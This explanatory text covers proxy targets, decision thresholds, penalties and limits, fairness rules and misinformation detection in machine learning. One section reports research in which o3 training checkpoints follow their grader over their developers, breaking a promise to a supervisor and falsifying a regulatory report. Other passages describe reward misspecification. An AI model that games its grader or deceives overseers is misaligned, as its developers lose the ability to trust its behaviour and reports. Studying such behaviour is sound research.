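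After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined health with costs, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because the new target included health and the test counted illnesses. Still, the repair took fairly little work, because the manufacturer kept the same data, predictors and training process.

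### What has happened to these tools since

The study does not name the product. Government Technology, reporting on an inquiry by New York regulators, identified it as Optum's Impact Pro. US senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to executives at major insurers about the findings.

Five years later, Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told the Senate Finance Committee that many of the biased algorithms the group had studied "remain in use today", though the written testimony doesn't say how many. KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash* reports that Obermeyer also said it was unclear whether the algorithm in the study was still on the market. According to the testimony, many developers were still selling predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs".

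Obermeyer wants public insurance programmes to refuse to pay for tools sold in this way. A developer would have to say exactly what its tool predicts, and someone would then test the predictions on independent data, both overall and for protected groups. The testing would not require access to the tool's code or inputs. Obermeyer has an interest in this proposal as a co-founder of a company that offers such tests, although the testimony describes the service as free and funded by charities.

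American regulation directs attention to a system's inputs rather than to what it predicts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* forbids covered health organisations from discriminating through such tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with input variables that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The tool in the 2019 study used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it. But the hospital could have examined every sensitive input without asking what the tool predicted. A federal court struck down parts of the wider rule in October 2025, but those parts concerned gender identity, according to the US health department (HHS, 2026).

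### When more information makes the prediction worse

Changing a biased target is the most direct repair, but a team may have no other target available. It then has to decide which predictors to give the model. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when the target is a proxy, an extra predictor can improve the prediction of the proxy, Y, but worsen the prediction of the true outcome, Y*. The usual advice to include every predictor, because a learning algorithm can ignore the useless ones, can therefore be bad advice when the target is a proxy.

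Their main example is crime. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant wants to know whether that person will commit an offence (Y*), but the records show only arrests (Y). Arrests depend partly on where the police are. In Seattle, for instance, researchers found that concentrating police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same.

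A hypothetical example shows how this can lead a model to make wrong predictions. Two people were each arrested twice last year for minor offences, one in a heavily policed area and the other in a lightly policed area. The average resident of either area commits eight such offences a year. Next year, each person will commit a number of offences halfway between the number they committed last year and that average.

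| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that an offence leads to arrest | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| Offences last year | 4 | 20 |
| Expected offences next year | 6 | 14 |
| Expected arrests next year | 3 | 1.4 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives these two people the same score. A model that also uses the area is more accurate about arrests, and correctly predicts more of them in the heavily policed area. But if a judge reads its score as a risk of offending, the person who will commit fewer offences looks more dangerous.

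The general result compares a simple model, which predicts Y from X, with a complex one, which predicts Y from X and an extra predictor Z. Write their predictions as Ŷ(X) and Ŷ(X,Z). If both models predict Y as well as their inputs allow, adding Z changes the mean squared error on the construct by

E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Ŷ(X))²] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y* | X)]

The first term is the average squared change that Z makes to the predictions, so it can't be negative. The second term involves a covariance, which is positive when, among people with the same X, the complex model tends to give higher predictions to those with higher Y*. If the covariance isn't positive, the second term doesn't offset the first and the error grows.

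A simpler *sign condition* follows when Z is a single predictor and the complex model's prediction changes linearly with Z. Leaving Z out gives better predictions of the construct if, among people with the same X, Z is unrelated to the construct or is related to the target and the construct with opposite signs. In the example, among people with the same arrest record, living in a heavily policed area is associated with more future arrests but fewer future offences, so the team should drop that predictor.

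Meeting the condition justifies dropping a predictor, but a predictor can do harm without meeting it. If Y and Y* are on the same scale, the formula implies that including Z does harm whenever its effect on the target is more than twice its effect on the construct, even if both effects have the same sign. But if the target differs from the construct only by independent random noise, the usual advice holds and extra information generally helps.

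A team can calculate only one of the two signs from its records, because the other involves Y*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another on those plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Because nobody had recorded actual offending, they simulated it under a range of assumptions. The simple model was better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than others of the same age with the same record, and the complex model was better if they were sufficiently more likely to do so. A team can't tell from the arrest data which assumption is true.

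For health, the researchers could use a more direct measure, which was whether a patient had at least three chronic diseases the following year. They took the public version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data, which is artificial but imitates the statistical patterns of the original, and trained two models to predict future costs. The complex model used 150 predictors, while the simple one used 128, all describing current health, and left out past costs and demographic facts. Whatever the size of the programme, the simple model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

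This is good evidence that dropping predictors can help even when the target stays wrong. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues removed all 22 together, so it is less clear which ones were harmful. Their complex model also used each patient's race, which the commercial tool did not, so removing predictors from that tool might help less. At least one company already leaves out past costs. Milliman (2020) explains that its MARA risk scores exclude them because a patient's costs may be high due to poor care rather than serious illness.

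### The pull of targets that are easy to predict

CarCorp's analysts switched targets depending on what they could predict from their data. Guo and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test whether people do this. They recruited 48 students in scientific and technical subjects, all with some training in machine learning, to play data scientists at a university during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one task, the university wanted to find students with mental health problems and offer them therapy. In the other, it wanted to find students whose academic performance had dropped and offer them tutoring.

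Each task came with ten yes-or-no survey answers. For mental health, they included "Frequently feel worried about mental health" and "Frequently washing hands". Participants could use one answer as the target or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible targets. For each candidate, the software trained a model and displayed its *sensitivity*, the share of positive cases the model found. Because sensitivity is measured against the chosen target, a model trained to find frequent hand-washers could have a high sensitivity and be no use for finding students who need therapy.

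Each participant used two of the software's four versions. The baseline version made no recommendations. The relevance-first version ranked the candidates by how closely their wording matched the purpose, and the performance-first version ranked them by sensitivity. The last version showed both measures and put the *Pareto front* at the top, meaning the candidates that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

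People who used the baseline or performance-first version chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant. With the baseline version, they tended to start with relevant targets and move towards those with high sensitivity, although the screen didn't recommend them. Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias". Displaying relevance reduced it considerably. The average relevance of the final choices was 1.16 standard deviations higher with the Pareto version than with the baseline, and 1.34 higher than with the performance-first version. Participants seemed not to notice the difference, since they rated their final choice as moderately relevant on average whichever version they used.

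The Pareto version may also have saved effort. Participants looked at 8.5 different candidates on average, compared with 14.8 for the baseline. They finished in just under five minutes instead of nearly seven, though the time difference could be due to chance.

One weakness is that a language model scored each target's relevance by comparing its wording with a description of the purpose. Two of the four versions displayed this score, and Guo and colleagues then used the same score to judge the results. People who can see a score tend to choose targets that do well on it. To check for this, Guo and colleagues built a second relevance score from participants' own comparisons of pairs of targets. The pattern was the same but weaker. The Pareto version still clearly beat the performance-first version, but its advantage over the baseline fell to 0.75 standard deviations and was no longer statistically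 significant at the 5 percent level. The evidence that ranking by performance leads people to choose less relevant targets is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so unaided.

The participants were also students. An experienced school counsellor might pay less attention to sensitivity, or might disagree with the language model about what is relevant. Guo and colleagues also deliberately picked survey answers for which relevance and performance conflicted, and for the academic task they reused the mental health data under different labels. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when the two conflict, but not how often they conflict in real projects.

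A less relevant prediction target is sometimes the right choice. Doctors would like twelve hours' warning of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but a reliable warning six hours ahead may help patients more than an unreliable one twelve hours ahead. A team should make this trade-off knowingly, which is harder if the only measure it sees is sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases the system catches.

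### Testing a candidate target

A team can't calculate the accuracy of g, but it can collect indirect evidence. Psychologists and social scientists have long faced the same problem with qualities such as intelligence. They ask whether a measure has *construct validity*, meaning that it captures what it is supposed to. The table adapts their tests to prediction targets and applies them to health costs as a measure of need.

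| Test | What the team does | Result for health costs |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Write the construct and the target side by side | "Needs care" and "will cost money" are different statements |
| Recording | Trace how an entry gets into the records and what a zero means | A patient who gets no care costs nothing, however ill |
| Reliability | Check that repeated measurements agree | Probably good, since insurers record bills carefully |
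| Convergence | Compare the target with other measures of the construct | Good on average, since sicker patients cost more |
| Separation | Check whether the target also follows things it should not | Poor, since costs also reflect access to care |
| Group comparison | Compare groups at the same level of the construct | Poor, since Black patients cost $1,801 less |
| Rival targets | Train models on several targets and compare whom they select | Black patients' share ranges from 14.1 to 26.7 percent |

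The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) offers a four-step procedure based on work with dozens of health organisations. As TechTarget summarises it, an organisation lists each algorithm with what it should ideally predict, what it actually predicts and its risk of bias. The organisation then repairs or abandons the faulty algorithms and keeps monitoring the rest.

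Comparing groups is an ordinary validity test, and health costs fail it as a measure of need. Adebamowo and colleagues argue that a conventional validity test would have approved costs, because bills are reliable and closely related to the use of care, but this applies only to a team that stops at checking reliability and correlation with related measures. To compare groups, the team needs a second measure of illness and has to think of splitting the results by group. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposes making this comparison a routine audit before deployment, using insurance claims linked to clinical records. The audit should cover more than race, since Obermeyer testified that costs also understate the needs of poorer, rural and less-educated patients.

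Adebamowo and colleagues are more convincing when they say that validity tests don't establish whether the construct is the right one to measure. For example, a hospital could measure patients' need perfectly when it should be predicting which patients would benefit from a case manager.

The effects of past actions also need checking. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) sets out a framework of the ways a target can differ from the construct, including measurement error, the effects of earlier interventions, and the selection of who gets into the data. The asthma patients are an example of an earlier intervention affecting the target, because intensive care had made them look low-risk. Obermeyer and colleagues had to consider the same possibility, because if the care programme had made patients healthier, their later health would have been a poor test of the score.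 They ran several checks and ruled out a large effect from the programme.

Some researchers have tried to automate part of this work. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a measure called AEquity, which is based on how easily an algorithm can learn about each group. Among patients whom a model labeled high-risk, Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on this measure when the target was total costs. When the target was active chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant. Among lower-risk patients, however, the groups differed under every target. A team can treat a gap like this as a warning about a target, but can't use it to tell which of two targets is closer to what patients need.

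### When only a small sample can be measured

Before using a proxy, a team should check whether it can record the construct itself. Emma Pierson and her co-authors trained a model on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported, instead of the arthritis severity grades that radiologists assign. The model's scores accounted for much more of the racial gap in pain than the radiologists' grades did, so they reflected pain that the grades had missed.

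Measuring the construct for everyone is often too expensive. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it for a small group, even one too small to train a model on, and using the results to choose between models. For example, a hospital might randomly select 400 Black and 400 White patients with similar scores and have nurses assess them in person. The hospital could then estimate the difference between the two groups' rates of serious need to within about 7 percentage points. These 800 patients would be too few to train a model with 150 predictors, but enough to reveal a large bias.

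The team can also use this sample to check the sign condition. It fits one simple model of the nurses' assessments and another of the recorded target, using the same predictors in both. If a predictor raises the estimate in one model and lowers it in the other, the team has a reason to drop it, provided the sample is large enough to be sure of both signs. The team can then use the sample to check whether the model finds more patients in need without the dropped predictors.

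The team has to draw the sample at random or correct for the way it chose the patients. If the nurses assess only patients who come to the clinic, they will miss the people whose bills are low because they never come. If the team includes extra patients from a small group or from near the threshold, it must give them less weight when it estimates totals for the whole population.

Sometimes a team can't collect even a small sample, as may be the case for crimes that nobody reports. The team can then simulate the construct under a range of plausible assumptions, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did with the felony cases. If one model performs best under all of them, the team can choose that model. If the best model changes with the assumptions, experts in the field have to judge which assumptions are believable, and the team should record their reasons. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise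 particular caution with predictors that have no obvious connection to the risk.

If every available target fails, Adebamowo and colleagues would base the response on what is wrong with the targets. A team might limit what it claims for the system, or document how the records were produced before going further. Adebamowo and colleagues would reject a use if its target is known to fail for the people concerned and no narrower claim would fix this. For a model of medical costs, limiting the claim could mean labeling the score "expected bills". The finance department could still use it to plan a budget, and nurses would know not to use it to find the sickest patients.

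## Putting harm into the score: costs, penalties and limits

Even with a well-chosen target, a team still has to decide what to do with a prediction. If a model estimates a pupil's risk of not graduating on time at 15 percent, the school has to choose whether to step in. That choice depends on how bad it is to help a pupil who didn't need it and how bad it is to miss one who did.

### From the costs of mistakes to a threshold

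Call the cost of a false positive C_FP and the cost of a false negative C_FN, and let p be the probability that the pupil will not graduate on time. Helping is a mistake only if the pupil would have graduated anyway, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the pupil would not have graduated, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The school should help when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

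Rearranging this gives p > t, where

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose the school considers a missed pupil nine times as bad as an unneeded offer of tutoring. Then t = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. For a pupil with a 15 percent risk, helping has an expected harm of 0.85 and doing nothing has an expected harm of 1.35, so the school should help. For a pupil with a 5 percent risk, the expected harms are 0.95 and 0.45, so it should not.

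A school can use the same costs to rank whole policies. Among the 1,000 imaginary Wisconsin pupils, a school that acts only on the high-risk label makes 77 false alarms and misses 35 pupils, for a total cost of 77 + 9 × 35 = 392. If it also acts on the moderate label, it makes 127 false alarms and misses 25 pupils, which lowers the total to 352. But if a miss is only three times as bad as a false alarm, the totals are 182 and 202, so the school should act only on the high-risk label. Medical researchers use the same ratio in a measure called net benefit.

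The formula assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. Wisconsin's are not, so a school there using a threshold of 0.1 would flag many pupils whose true risk is below that. The formula also assumes that the school can act on every alarm and that a mistake is equally harmful whoever it affects.

### Who sets the costs

Every threshold implies a ratio between how bad a miss is and how bad a false alarm is, even if nobody chose that ratio. Wisconsin labels pupils high risk when their estimated risk is above about 0.245. A school that acts only on that label treats a miss as about three times as bad as a false alarm.

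Changing the values assigned to correct and wrong decisions can change who is detained, even if the model stays the same. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, trained a model on records of defendants whom COMPAS had scored, and calculated the best risk threshold for detaining people. When they gave each correct decision a value of 1 and each mistake a value of −1, the threshold was 0.5. Changing the value of a wrong detention to −10 raised it to 0.85. When they instead gave −10 to the release of someone who went on to reoffend, it fell to 0.15. A defendant with a predicted risk of 50 percent would therefore be released under the 0.85 threshold but detained under the 0.15 threshold.

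Baumann and colleagues say that decision makers can often estimate these values easily, since a bank knows what it earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. But those are only the bank's own gains and losses. In one of their examples, a repaid loan earns the bank 7 and a default costs it 3, so it should lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.3. Suppose that refusing a reliable applicant also costs the applicant 3. The threshold falls to 3 / (3 + 10), or about 0.23. If a default instead costs the borrower 4 on top of the bank's loss, the threshold rises to 7 / (7 + 7) = 0.5. Counting other people's losses can therefore raise or lower the threshold, and a bank has little reason to count them unless someone makes it. A team can at least publish its ratio, so that the people it affects can dispute it.

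### Penalties and limits

Many systems are designed to serve several aims at once. X, for example, ranks posts by a weighted sum of the reactions it predicts. Developers can add a harm to such a sum with a negative weight, which makes it a *penalty*. They can instead set a *limit* on the harm and reject any version of the system that exceeds it, however well it performs otherwise.

Suppose a video site is choosing between three ways of ranking videos. It scores each one as the minutes each user watches per day, minus a weight times the number of harmful videos that 100 users see.

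| Ranking | Minutes watched | Harmful videos | Score with a weight of 2 | Score with a weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 1 | 38 | 37 |
| Middle | 44 | 3 | 38 | 35 |
| Aggressive | 60 | 9 | 42 | 33 |

With a weight of 2, the aggressive ranking scores highest, because its 20 extra minutes of viewing outweigh the penalty for its eight extra harmful videos. With a weight of 3, the cautious ranking scores highest. But if engineers then raised viewing under the aggressive ranking to 70 minutes, its score would rise to 43, again the highest. A limit of three harmful videos rules out the aggressive ranking no matter how long people watch. The site would then choose the middle ranking, which has more viewing than the cautious one.

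No weight leads to the middle ranking, because it beats the cautious one only if the weight is below 2 and the aggressive one only if the weight is above about 2.7. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that the same thing can happen in model training. In *convex* problems, where the curve of possible trade-offs has no dents, some weight always leads to the best solution within the limit, but training a neural network is rarely a convex problem. In the paper's simple non-convex example, every penalty weight below 1 gives a solution that ignores the limit, and every weight above 1 gives one that goes much further than the limit requires and performs badly.

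Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take a lot of trial and error, because nobody can tell from a weight of 2 how many harmful videos to expect. Ramirez and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that aimed to remove at least half of a neural network's parameters. They needed seven full training runs to find a penalty that did this without removing many more.

They recommend methods that work with the limit directly. The simplest is the *Lagrangian* method, which adjusts the weight during training. The developers state the limit, ε, and the algorithm repeatedly measures the harm, g, and updates the weight, λ:

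λ ← max(0, λ + η(g − ε))

Here η controls how fast the weight changes. The weight grows while the model is over the harm limit, which makes training focus on reducing harm. It shrinks once the model is safely under the limit, and training returns to the main task.

Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small classification task that required the model's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 fixed penalties across six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. Of the penalties that met the requirement, the closest to the target gave 74 percent accuracy. The Lagrangian method hit the target for 15 of the 20 values of η and reached 84 percent accuracy, with about 5 percent more training time. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty that worked, so the experiment shows only that a limit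 is easier to hit with the Lagrangian method.

The argument about accountability is more important for societal harm. Outsiders can check whether a site keeps to a limit of three harmful videos. A site that raises the limit to five has visibly relaxed a rule, while one that lowers a penalty weight from 3 to 2 may seem only to be tuning its software.

Penalties still make sense for preferences with no natural cutoff, such as a mild preference for shorter videos. Limits also have practical problems. The weight in the Lagrangian method can keep swinging up and down, and a model that stays within a limit on its training data can exceed it on new data.

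### Returning a model only if it passes a test

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a way to deal with new data, and *Science* published a later version in 2019. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a harm and a limit, and also chooses δ, the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm will return a model that breaks the limit. If D is the training data, a(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from it, and g is the amount by which the model exceeds the limit, the algorithm must satisfy

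Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

In the 2019 version, the algorithm sets aside part of the data and uses the rest to find a promising model. It then estimates the model's harm on the data it set aside and uses a statistical test to calculate an upper bound that the true harm is unlikely to exceed. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

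For example, suppose the limit on the gap between two groups is 0.05, and the model's estimated gap is 0.03 with a margin of error of 0.03. The upper bound is 0.06, so the model fails. With four times as much test data, the margin would halve, the bound would be 0.045, and the same model would pass. A team with little data may therefore get no model, which is safer than one whose effects it can't judge.

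Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on records of 43,303 university students, predicting their grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95 percent.

They also ran 200 simulated trials of insulin dosing for a person with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm whose objective penalized dangerously low blood sugar still often proposed doses that made it more common. It also changed the treatment every time, however little data it had. The Seldonian algorithm kept the existing treatment until it had evidence that a new one was safe. It never made low blood sugar more common, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. A heavier penalty might have helped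 the standard algorithm, but its user would have had to find the right weight, and testing different weights on a patient risks harming them.

The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the test data, and it weakens if a team keeps submitting models to the same test until one passes. Thomas and colleagues also say that their framework does nothing about harms the user never considered.

### Fairness limits that backfire

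A system can satisfy a limit in a way that the people who set the limit did not expect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Zurich, includes several cases in which a fairness rule left some people worse off.

One comes from the study with Hannák and Heitz. They calculated how a profit-seeking bank would comply with a rule that approved borrowers must repay at the same rate in every group. In one simulation, the average chance of repaying was 39 percent in a large group and 60 percent in a group a tenth of its size. The bank could equalise the rates by turning away many people from the large group, but it would lose a lot of business. It was more profitable to lower the small group's repayment rate by lending to everyone in that group with a chance of repaying below 84 percent and refusing the most reliable applicants.

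The defendants' data gave a similarly perverse result. When releasing a future reoffender had a value of −10, the best threshold without a fairness rule was 0.15 for everyone. At that threshold, 42 percent of detained white defendants would have reoffended, compared with 50 percent of detained non-white defendants. A fairness rule requiring these two rates to match raised the threshold to 0.27 for white defendants and lowered it to 0.05 for everyone else. The court would then detain almost all non-white defendants.

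These calculations assume a decision maker that cares only about its own objective and following the rule as written. They don't show that any bank or court has acted this way. Other fairness rules, such as approving the same share of each group, do not lead a decision maker to refuse a group's best applicants. A regulator could also add a second rule that nobody may be refused while a riskier applicant from the same group is approved.

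The thesis also simulates online advertising, where it can cost more to reach one group than another. Making the audience more equal often led to *leveling down*, in which the better-served group saw fewer ads and the other group gained nothing. Baumann found that the platform can avoid this by bearing the cost of fairness instead of passing it on.

Meta's housing ads provide some field evidence for this. In 2022, Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to limit the *variance* of these ads, the mismatch between the people eligible to see an ad and the people Meta shows it to. If half the eligible audience is male but men receive only 40 percent of an ad's showings, the variance is 10 percent. Meta reduces it by automatically adjusting advertisers' bids to show the ad to each user.

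For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair a housing ad to switch the system on. The system worked by its own measure. In all 18 pairs that tested for race, racial variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. But with the system on, the ads reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02 percent. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the ad with the system on.

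Imana and colleagues used small budgets and ads that were not really for housing, so the size of the effect may differ for actual landlords. Their analysis of the settlement's terms doesn't depend on those tests. The limit counts showings rather than people, so Meta could satisfy it by showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. It also counts small and large ads equally. The settlement lets Meta leave 19 percent of the larger housing ads above the 10 percent limit for race. In a sample of political ads, the biggest 19 percent received 78.9 percent of all showings. The researchers also tested an alternative that splits an advertiser's budget between groups. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so fairness did not require the losses.

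### Harms left out of the score

Costs, penalties and limits cover only the harms that someone has named. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of what happens when something is left out. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise forever. The designers give the system a score that includes only some of the attributes, and the system raises that score as far as resources allow.

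If such a system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its score ends up at its lowest possible value. The system has not settled while any omitted attribute is above its minimum, because it can still raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources on an attribute the score includes.

Their example is a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention, the model caps the sum of the four numbers' squares at 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement. The table applies these formulas to simple starting values.

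| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system helps, because revenue and engagement are low and a little attention raises them a lot. After the middle stage, each further gain in revenue and engagement does more harm than good, but the score keeps rising, so a team that watched only the score would see steady progress. Between the last two rows, the score rises by about 0.14 while diversity and well-being each fall by 1.

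Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result. Suppose that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or undesirable, and that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Then total value eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the designers put in the score.

The theorem assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources, but in practice a healthy community may attract advertisers. It also assumes that the system optimises without end, whereas real companies run out of time, money or ideas. The theorem is a reason to watch what a score leaves out, but it can't predict how much damage a particular recommender will do.

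Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the system leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard to build because the list of things to leave alone is long and partly unknown. The second is to update the score regularly so that it includes whatever is worth most per unit of resources at the time. In the table, the designers would score revenue and engagement at the start, and stop once all four attributes reached 5. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The designers can also combine the remedies by scoring only the most and least valuable attributes in each round and freezing the rest, which leads to the best possible state. But they can update the score only if they can see all four attributes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community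 well-being as extremely challenging to measure.

A score that includes every relevant attribute can still be wrong. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes scores that give the right aims the wrong weights, those that measure an aim by the wrong quantity, and those that cover too small an area, as when a city measures congestion only on its main roads. Adding terms to a score can also do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent must pass through an intermediate step to reach its goal. If the designers attach even a small reward to that step, the agent can earn the highest average reward by staying there instead of going on to the goal.

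### Models that follow the grader

Developers train many language models by *reinforcement learning*, in which an automated *grader* scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intended, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the outputs which of the two the model is doing.

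Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model follows its grader or its developer's leaders. They took four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders prefer single ones. In another copy's, the preferences are reversed. If each copy writes code in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader rather than the leaders.

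The researchers repeated this with other points of coding style, and with users and a fictional EU law in place of OpenAI's leaders. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones. This trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leaders, the results changed much less during training.

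The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needs the tool to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time after training on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. When the documents said that the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished, it broke its promise 9 percent of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

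When Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, but on three of four tests it wrongly showed a user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The documents may also differ in ways the researchers did not notice. They found that none of the other explanations they examined, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, accounted for the trend. The results come from a single training run and, because the checkpoints had no safety training, don't show how often the released o3 breaks promises.

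When a team includes harm in a model's score, the model may stay within a limit only where it predicts that a grader will check. The usual fix is to add training cases in which the intended behaviour and the rewarded behaviour differ. Højmark and colleagues doubt this will be enough, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score just as well on the new cases as one that does what its developers want.

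## Misinformation detection: choosing what to flag

Misinformation is a construct, so developers need a proxy to detect it. Facebook's developers trained a model to predict how likely an outside fact-checker was to rate a post false, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. The model's inputs included whether the page sharing the post had often spread false news, whether comments expressed disbelief, and whether users had reported the post. Facebook used the predictions to choose which posts to send to fact-checkers. PolitiFact explains that the fact-checkers chose what to check by their own editorial standards, and that Meta, Facebook's owner, then showed the posts they rated false to fewer people.

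A fact-checker's rating is a sensible target for a detector, but it is an imperfect measure of whether a post is misinformation, because fact-checkers can be wrong and never examine most posts.

### Three predictions in a row

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, divide automated detection into three stages, each with its own target variable.

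| Stage | What the system predicts | Who supplies the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Check-worthiness | Whether a claim deserves checking | Paid coders, survey respondents, or readers through what they search for |
| Evidence retrieval | Which documents bear on the claim, ranked by relevance | Search engines, people who rate websites, and archives of earlier fact-checks |
| Verdict | Whether the claim is true | Professional fact-checkers or groups of ordinary people |

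To label claims by check-worthiness, the developers of one system had coders sort sentences from political speeches into opinions, unimportant facts, and facts the public would want checked. The fact-checking site Snopes writes about whatever most of its readers are asking about. Both approaches use majority interest as a proxy for importance. A rumour aimed at a small immigrant community can do serious damage even if it interests no one else, and a model trained on these labels will learn not to flag it.

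Some systems search the web for evidence. FAKTA, for example, uses Google and weighs each document by its source's credibility, using a database of ratings for about 4,300 sources. But a commercial search engine may rank pages by how many clicks they attract, and raters may mark down a reliable outlet they don't know. Other systems compare a new claim with claims that fact-checkers have already examined. This works best where there are many fact-checkers. Neumann and colleagues count about 136 fact-checking organisations per billion people in North America and 133 in Europe, but only 25 in Africa and 19 in Asia.

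Ordinary people can reasonably substitute for professional fact-checkers in judging whether a claim is true. Jennifer Allen and her co-authors found that the average rating from a small, politically balanced group closely tracked the average from a few fact-checkers, although they studied mostly American political claims. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) also found that paid non-experts often agreed with experts, but their judgments varied with timing and experience and were susceptible to cognitive biases. Averages can also hide useful disagreement. A group whose ratings differ sharply from the fact-checkers' may have been misled, or may know something the fact-checkers don't.

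### Labeling claims or labeling sources

A team can label single claims or the sources that publish them. A label on a claim is specific, and readers can inspect the evidence for it, but checking claims is slow. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) describes expert fact-checkers as reliable but unable to keep up with the volume of posts. Judging claims separately can also miss harm that builds up. A Ukrainian fact-checker interviewed for *Misinformation as a Harm* (Sehat, Li and colleagues, 2024) cited a doctored picture of the boxer Mike Tyson in a T-shirt with an anti-vaccination emblem. The picture is a silly fake on its own, but it adds to a larger story that respected people reject vaccines.

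A label on a source covers everything it publishes, including a story that appeared a minute ago, but this method produces many wrong labels. If an unreliable site publishes 100 stories and 20 are false, labelling them all false gets 80 wrong. A model trained on those labels may learn to recognise the site's style instead of falsehood. Good sources also make mistakes. Neumann and colleagues recall that the *New York Times* published claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and later admitted failings in its reporting. A system that trusted the newspaper could have used those stories as evidence against people who doubted the claims.

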